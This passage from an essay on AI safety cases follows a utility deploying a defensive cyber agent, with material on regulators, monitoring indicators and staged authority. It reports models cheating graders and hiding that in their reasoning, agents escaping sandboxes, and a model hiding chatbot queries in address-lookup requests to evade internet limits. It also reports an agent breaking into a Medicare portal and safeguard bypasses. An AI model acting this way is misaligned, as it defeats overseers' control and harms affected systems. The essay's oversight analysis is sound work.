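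The most damaging example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod surveillance aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. The people involved had treated the case as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for some 30 years was safe.

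Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep making such arguments, but in shorter documents called "risk cases", written by people who knew the aircraft. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry rejected that idea, and it regards "paper safety" as the result of doing safety cases badly. This is partly true, but it would excuse any failure, since a case that missed a fatal hazard was by definition a bad one. A more useful test is whether writing the case changed anything. The example utility's case led it to require approval for isolating gateways and to fit key switches. If a year of work on the case had changed nothing, the utility would have had good reason to suspect that it was just paperwork.

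Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired. In much of the AI work, researchers instead argue, once a model is finished, that tests have found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that firing birds into it is only one of many checks. They also object to details, such as the cyber template's claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, because the template supports this claim directly with evidence and doesn't argue why that evidence is enough.

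AI researchers can reply that they meant to cover development too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some papers mention the earlier stages, but find that these papers give little detail about them. The comparison with engines is also limited, because an engineer can calculate the strength of a fan blade from its shape and material, but nobody can yet calculate from a training plan whether the model will stay in scope. The argument for an AI model therefore has to rely more on tests, which is a reason to have less confidence in it.

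Other critics would drop safety cases altogether. Greenblatt, for example, has argued that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is what a safety case is for. Bowen and colleagues took British military standards to mean that testing can stop once a developer has one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues respond similarly that, in practice, the Ministry of Defence keeps reassessing equipment until it leaves service.

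### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases to models that are still in training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In these runs, an automated grader rewards attempts that score well, which can teach a model to cheat, as it did before the Hugging Face incident.

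The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing a framework for them. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

The guidelines deal first with training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants people and AI agents to check the training data, and graders to penalise models that exploit flaws in a task. The graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might then learn to write reasoning that scores well but hides a plan to cheat. Developers should also measure how often a model recognises tests, and set a level at which training must stop.

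OpenAI recommends repeatedly using versions of the model in training to attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch. Agents escaped through such a service in July. OpenAI also recommends storing records where nobody can alter them and using a monitor that can pause a run automatically. Thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists further guidelines on how the company makes decisions. Staff record their dissent and imagine in advance how a run might go wrong, senior leaders approve the run, and the company keeps the ability to roll back. After an incident, investigators look for the root cause.

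By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as already in use and as one of several new requirements that slow the release of models. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and four outside organisations have agreed to examine parts of its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. So far, the company has published guidance and an account of its process. It does not appear to have released a completed case with its claims, evidence and unresolved defeaters, so outsiders cannot yet tell how strong the arguments are.

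Thezvi thinks that even a developer who followed all the guidelines would lack an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and worries about relying on a list of known risks. He would also count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a barrier stopped it. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, argues that AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear and aviation industries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*.

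The guidelines address part of the objection from Feakins and colleagues, because developers who follow them must justify training while they can still change it. But the guidelines begin at reinforcement learning, after the developer has chosen the model's design and done most of its early training, and they do not cover deployment. The example utility could use a completed training case as evidence for its third premise, particularly if the case showed that OpenAI had found and removed rewards for cheating.

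## Who approves the case and what reopens it

Even if OpenAI completed a training case, most of the example utility's argument would still need to be written, because OpenAI doesn't know which gateway serves the hospital or how long a crew takes to get there. The two companies therefore have to write the case together. Someone then has to decide whether it is good enough and how long the approval should last.

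### What the developer and the utility owe each other

Each of the five premises needs evidence from both companies.

| Premise | The developer supplies | The utility supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The hazards are known | Ways the model has misbehaved, in tests and with other customers | The control structure, and what each wrong action could do in a storm |
| The agent's authority is limited | The tools and connections that the model needs | Tests of the key switches, the one-way link and the caps on actions |
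| The agent stays in scope | Numbers of tests and breaches, with the instructions and safeguards used | Its own instructions to the agent, and results from impossible tasks on its replica |
| The agent defends without causing outages | Results from staged intrusions, and how often safeguards stop legitimate work | False isolations and lost contact with substations during shadow running |
| Nobody else can take it over | Who can alter or copy the model, and how often planted instructions succeed | Who can give the agent orders, and how staff protect its keys |

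The case could fail even if everything in both columns is accurate, because each company may leave an assumption for the other to check. Anthropic and Irregular made this mistake with the test network that neither knew was connected to the internet. Suppose the developer tested the model with a tool that isolates one machine per command, but the utility's tool accepts a list of machines. A bad command that isolated one machine in the tests could isolate several at the utility. The developer and the utility should keep a shared list of such assumptions and name a person to check each one.

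The utility also needs staff who can judge what the developer sends. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, expects this of the operators it licenses. Its guide for inspectors, *Safety cases* (2026), says suppliers may do some of the work, but the licensee must be able to understand the case and act on it, and remains legally responsible for it. ONR also wants the people who will use the case to help prepare it. At the utility, a control-room operator might have pointed out that the morning shift logs in through the office password server. Licensees must also disclose any use of AI in preparing the case. The utility should do the same if its agent drafts part of the argument for its own deployment.

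A utility cannot inspect a closed model the way a nuclear operator can take apart a supplier's pump. The developer also has good reason to withhold details of its safeguards that would help an attacker. An outside evaluator who has seen those details could tell the utility whether they support the developer's claims.

### How regulators approve safety cases

British nuclear operators need an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) look for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, but do not require a particular notation. The operator should have an adequate case before each new stage of a project. Before construction, for instance, it should be able to show that the planned layout will allow safe operation.

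The operator must also review the case periodically, and ONR would not expect more than ten years between reviews without a robust justification. An operator may bring a review forward because of ageing equipment, changed standards or relevant experience at another plant. If a review uncovers a major shortfall, ONR expects the operator to act immediately. An operator that cannot justify running until the next review needs a safety case for the meantime and a plan for a safe shutdown that covers any hazards remaining afterwards.

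The regulator must accept an offshore platform's safety case before production starts, and the operator must review the case thoroughly at least every five years. After a material change, such as new equipment that alters the main hazards, the operator must revise the case and the regulator must accept it again. Independent specialists also check the equipment that safety depends on.

In June 2026, ONR replaced two guides with its current, simpler one. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes the aim as making safety cases practical documents again, which operators use to run their sites. This is close to what Haddon-Cave wanted after the Nimrod accident.

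British electricity distributors do not have to submit safety cases in this way, so the example utility must arrange its own approval. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The weakness is that leaders who want to release a product can overrule the group. A utility director who expects the agent to cut staff costs would have a similar conflict of interest. The utility could let its control-room manager veto giving the agent any power that affects the gateways, and pay an outside engineer to challenge the case before the board decides. The approval should specify the model version and expire after the twelve months that the top claim covers.

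### What nuclear regulators have published on AI

In 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which sets out principles rather than formal guidance. The regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how autonomously the system acts. When a failure would be serious, they ask whether anybody can check the system's output before it takes effect. If there is no time to check, either the AI must work properly or something more robust must limit the damage when it fails.

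The actions of the example utility's agent fall into several of these categories. Isolating a laptop without approval combines high autonomy with minor consequences. Isolating a gateway could kill someone, but the operator has time to check the request. The utility forbids patching relays without approval, which would combine serious consequences with no check.

The regulators also give an example of how an apparently harmless system can affect safety. An AI recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine, the turbine then shuts down more often, and each shutdown makes extra demands on the reactor's safety systems. The regulators advise using the simplest technology that will do the job, which may not be AI.

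ONR has since commissioned research on how it might regulate AI. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), by the British safety consultancy Adelard, distinguishes four levels of autonomy: informative, advisory, limited control and fully autonomous. It recommends developing and trying out assurance methods for levels up to limited control before attempting full autonomy. Adelard also considers how easily people can detect a failure. A plausible but wrong answer may go unnoticed until other equipment is affected, so a human supervisor is not always a safeguard. Adelard judges that the nuclear industry is early in the first of three phases and that AI in control rooms belongs to the third, three to ten years away.

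Practical experience is limited. In May 2026, ONR reported on a seven-month project in which regulators and industry jointly studied AI that interprets images or classifies data. A project run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency included a mock safety case for AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). Neither project covered an agent that changes live systems, so the utility has no approved case to copy.

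### AI law and outside evaluators

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including safety components used in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier must manage the system's risks throughout its life, document it, design it to keep logs and allow human oversight, and test its accuracy and security. The organisation using it must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise it, and stop using it if it appears to present a risk. Suppliers of infrastructure systems generally assess their own compliance rather than seek a regulator's approval.

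These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. They would not bind a distributor that operates only in Great Britain, but one in Ireland or France would have to work out whether its agent counts as a safety component.

The EU AI Act may not classify a defensive agent as high-risk. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. Systems that monitor water pressure are among its examples of components that may qualify. The exclusion is sensible because without it an operator might have to treat each AI-based virus scanner as high-risk, which would slow down security updates. But the recital classifies components by their purpose, even though the danger depends on what they can do. An agent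 that cuts off a gateway during a storm is just as dangerous if its only purpose was to stop an intruder.

An operator should be cautious about relying on the exclusion. A recital helps courts interpret the law but does not create a binding exemption by itself. An agent that also schedules maintenance or advises on switching would no longer be solely for cybersecurity. An operator that turns a general-purpose model into an agent for a high-risk use may take on the supplier's duties as well as its own.

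The US state of Illinois will require independent audits of advanced AI developers from 2028. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator could check what the utility cannot see, such as whether the developer left bad results out of its report. But both promises are voluntary and give customers no right to read the findings. The utility should ask which version the evaluators examined, what access they had and whether they could publish their disagreements. It would still have to arrange its own review of the substations.

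### Indicators tied to claims

An approved case can become wrong without anyone noticing. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partly automated system for keeping a case up to date, using methods developed for self-driving cars. Each important claim has an indicator, a measurement that would change if the claim stopped being true. When the indicator crosses a set threshold, people review the claim and any that depend on it. The proposed system also links the argument to records of the AI, so software can flag a claim when its evidence changes. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the idea on the 2024 template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. They stress that the first version of the argument still has to be right, particularly for severe risks.

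The example utility could begin with four indicators.

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stays in scope | Out-of-scope commands, including blocked ones | 1 | The agent may only read until engineers explain the command |
| The monitor detects forbidden actions | Staged actions that raise no alarm | 1 | The agent may only read until engineers repair the monitor |
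| False isolations of laptops are no more common than expected | False isolations in a month | 187 | Engineers review the detector and the agent |
| Operators refuse bad gateway requests | Planted bad requests that an operator approves | 1 | The agent stops sending gateway requests until the cause is clear |

The utility does not track blackouts caused by the agent, because they should be so rare that its first warning would be a blackout itself.

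The threshold of 187 comes from the earlier example, in which about five false flags a day, or 150 in a 30-day month, remained after the agent had investigated them. If they occur independently, the monthly count has a standard deviation of √150, or about 12. Three standard deviations above the average is about 187, which chance alone would exceed about once in 50 years. A threshold of 165 would raise a false alarm about one month in ten. But if the average rose to 165, the count would take about two years to exceed 187. The utility could do a quick check when the count exceeds 165 and a formal review when it exceeds 187.

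Staff also need a rule for when they are unsure. OpenAI expects its staff to pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security. On 20 September, staff took longer than that to stop a model in training that had got round the company's internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The utility should therefore rehearse each response, including at night.

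### What should reopen the case

The September incident also shows how one failed assumption can affect more than the system where it was found. OpenAI wrote that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The model was blocked from contacting a chatbot directly, so it hid its questions for the chatbot in requests to the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused training and evaluation of all its most capable models because the same gap might have affected them.

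The utility should reopen its own case after any of these events:

- The developer releases a new model version or changes the safeguards. The utility repeats its tests of scope, planted instructions and false alarms before switching over.
- Somebody gives the agent a new tool or connection. Analysts redraw the control structure and work out again what the agent could reach.
- The developer or an outside tester measures a new capability. If the model can now escape a type of restricted environment that the utility uses, engineers recheck the limits on the agent's authority.
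- An incident occurs anywhere with the same model. Analysts identify any claim that the incident contradicts, even if the other organisation has no substations.

Three of these events may happen without the utility knowing, so its contract should require the developer to report them within a day. Services Australia waited about twelve weeks to learn that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal. The contract should also require advance notice of new versions, because a day's warning would not leave time for testing.

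A fixed review date helps catch gradual changes but would miss some of these events. Under EU rules, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk. The second rule matters because GPT-6.2 Astra arrived only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

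*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, likewise combines scheduled reviews with event triggers. Each approval has an expiry date and a list of conditions that would invalidate it. A review can end in renewal, restriction or a complete stop, and need not repeat every test. The framework's timetables and thresholds are illustrative and have no experimental support, but explicit triggers would still improve on some current rules. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the American military's main guidance for buying software does not specify when a changed AI system needs a new authorisation, so officials have to piece the answer together from several other documents.

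If every incident report led to a full review, staff would soon stop taking reviews seriously. An engineer could spend an hour checking each report against the list of claims, and start a larger review only if a claim was in doubt. The engineer should record the reason for taking no action, so that others can spot a pattern of excuses.

### Raising authority in stages

The utility can approve the agent's powers in stages, starting with read-only access and adding others as evidence accumulates, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended after the Hugging Face breach.

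| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Read logs and exported readings, and report what it finds | The one-way link blocks every command that testers send. Staff can quickly cancel a stolen key. |
| Recommend | Draft fixes and requests for staff to carry out | Analysts have compared 90 days of reports with their own findings. Hired attackers have tried to plant instructions in the logs. |
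| Act with approval | Patch office servers and isolate office machines once a person agrees | The agent has passed scope tests that include many impossible tasks. Approvers have refused planted bad requests. Staff have practised undoing each action. |
| Act alone | Isolate up to five laptops and disable up to five ordinary accounts | A supervised trial shows that the agent does better than engineers with an advisory tool. The caps hold when engineers try to exceed them. |

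Even the first stage carries some risk. Adelard notes that a system that only provides information can be dangerous if it misleads operators making a critical decision. At the utility, an incorrect report that a gateway was uninfected could lead staff to leave an intruder connected to the breakers.

Before letting the agent act alone, the utility can require that it never ask to isolate a machine outside the approved list. It cannot require a record without mistakes, because about five of the 14 or so laptops the agent flags each day will be harmless. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 requests with none outside the list would put the rate of that error below 1%. At 14 requests a day, this would take about three weeks. An engineer who has not seen the operator's decisions should check the requests against the list, since the operator may approve a wrong request out of habit.

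People should decide whether to promote the agent, but demotion should be automatic when an indicator crosses a serious threshold. A new model version should start at the recommending stage while the old one continues to act. Gateways and relays stay outside this promotion process, because the agent's record on laptops, however good, doesn't show that it can tell when cutting off a substation would be dangerous.

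Ninety days of shadow running, three weeks of approved requests and a trial lasting a few months could together take longer than the four to seven months by which the best closed models lead open ones. Attackers could then have open models as capable as the best closed models were when the shadow running began, before the trial ends. The agent drafts fixes from the second stage onwards, so the delay would mainly slow the containment of intruders in the office network. The utility could shorten the later stages if it saw more intrusions there.

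### When the model disappears

Taking the agent away can also be dangerous. By the time it acts alone, staff may depend on it to investigate alerts, and the developer or a government can switch it off without consulting the utility. The utility's analysts should therefore add hazard H6, "Nobody can detect or contain an intruder in the office network."

On Friday 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models that had been available for three days. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, was for a small group of trusted defenders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 p.m. Eastern. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic could not verify users' nationalities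 in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that less capable models could find the same flaws. The utility would have lost its agent whether or not that is true, and the agent could not have prevented this by behaving better.

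The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, including for foreign partners, so a British utility that depended on it could have waited longer.

Fable 5 also came back with a new filter that blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often and sent them to an older model, Opus 4.8. An agent built on Fable 5 might have switched models in the middle of a repair. A returning agent should therefore go back to the recommending stage until the utility has repeated the tests. It should also discard its unfinished tasks, because the network may have changed while it was unavailable.

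Customers do not appear to have lost access during OpenAI's September pause, which lasted 11 days according to ITHome, a Chinese technology news site. The measures Business Standard describes applied to training, evaluation and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models after an internal research run went wrong. The pause could still have affected a utility that was waiting for a new version, and OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved. If a developer extended such a pause to customers, a ban on tool use would completely disable a defensive agent, which needs tools for everything it does.

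The utility can use the earlier false-alarm figures to estimate how many staff it would need during a suspension. Its detector flags about 110 alerts a day, and the agent reduces these to about 14. If a person takes half an hour to check each one, 14 alerts take seven hours, or one analyst's shift. Without the agent, 110 alerts would take 55 hours, or seven analysts' shifts. A utility that had cut its team to one analyst could check only about 16 alerts a day, and over 19 days it would leave nearly 1,800 unchecked.

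A second supplier would help only if the same event did not affect both. The American government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at about the time of the Anthropic suspension (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Buying the same model through a cloud company would not have helped, because the suspension also covered platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026).

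An open-weight model on the utility's own computers would be harder for anyone else to switch off. It would be less capable than the best closed models, but could still sort alerts for people to check. The utility would need to test it in advance and write a smaller safety case for that use. The utility should also keep a contract with a security firm whose analysts can step in without relying on the same model, and plan for at least 30 days without the agent.

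To prepare for the agent stopping, the utility should keep a list of the machines it has isolated and the accounts it has disabled where staff can read it without the agent. Half-finished patches should stop at the first group of computers, and staff should know how to undo them. The utility can test these preparations by switching the agent off without warning for a full day every three months and measuring how long staff take to contain a staged intrusion. If they cannot contain it, the utility should rebuild its team before giving the agent more authority. Otherwise, managers who cannot do without the agent will be tempted to explain away the warning when an indicator crosses its threshold.
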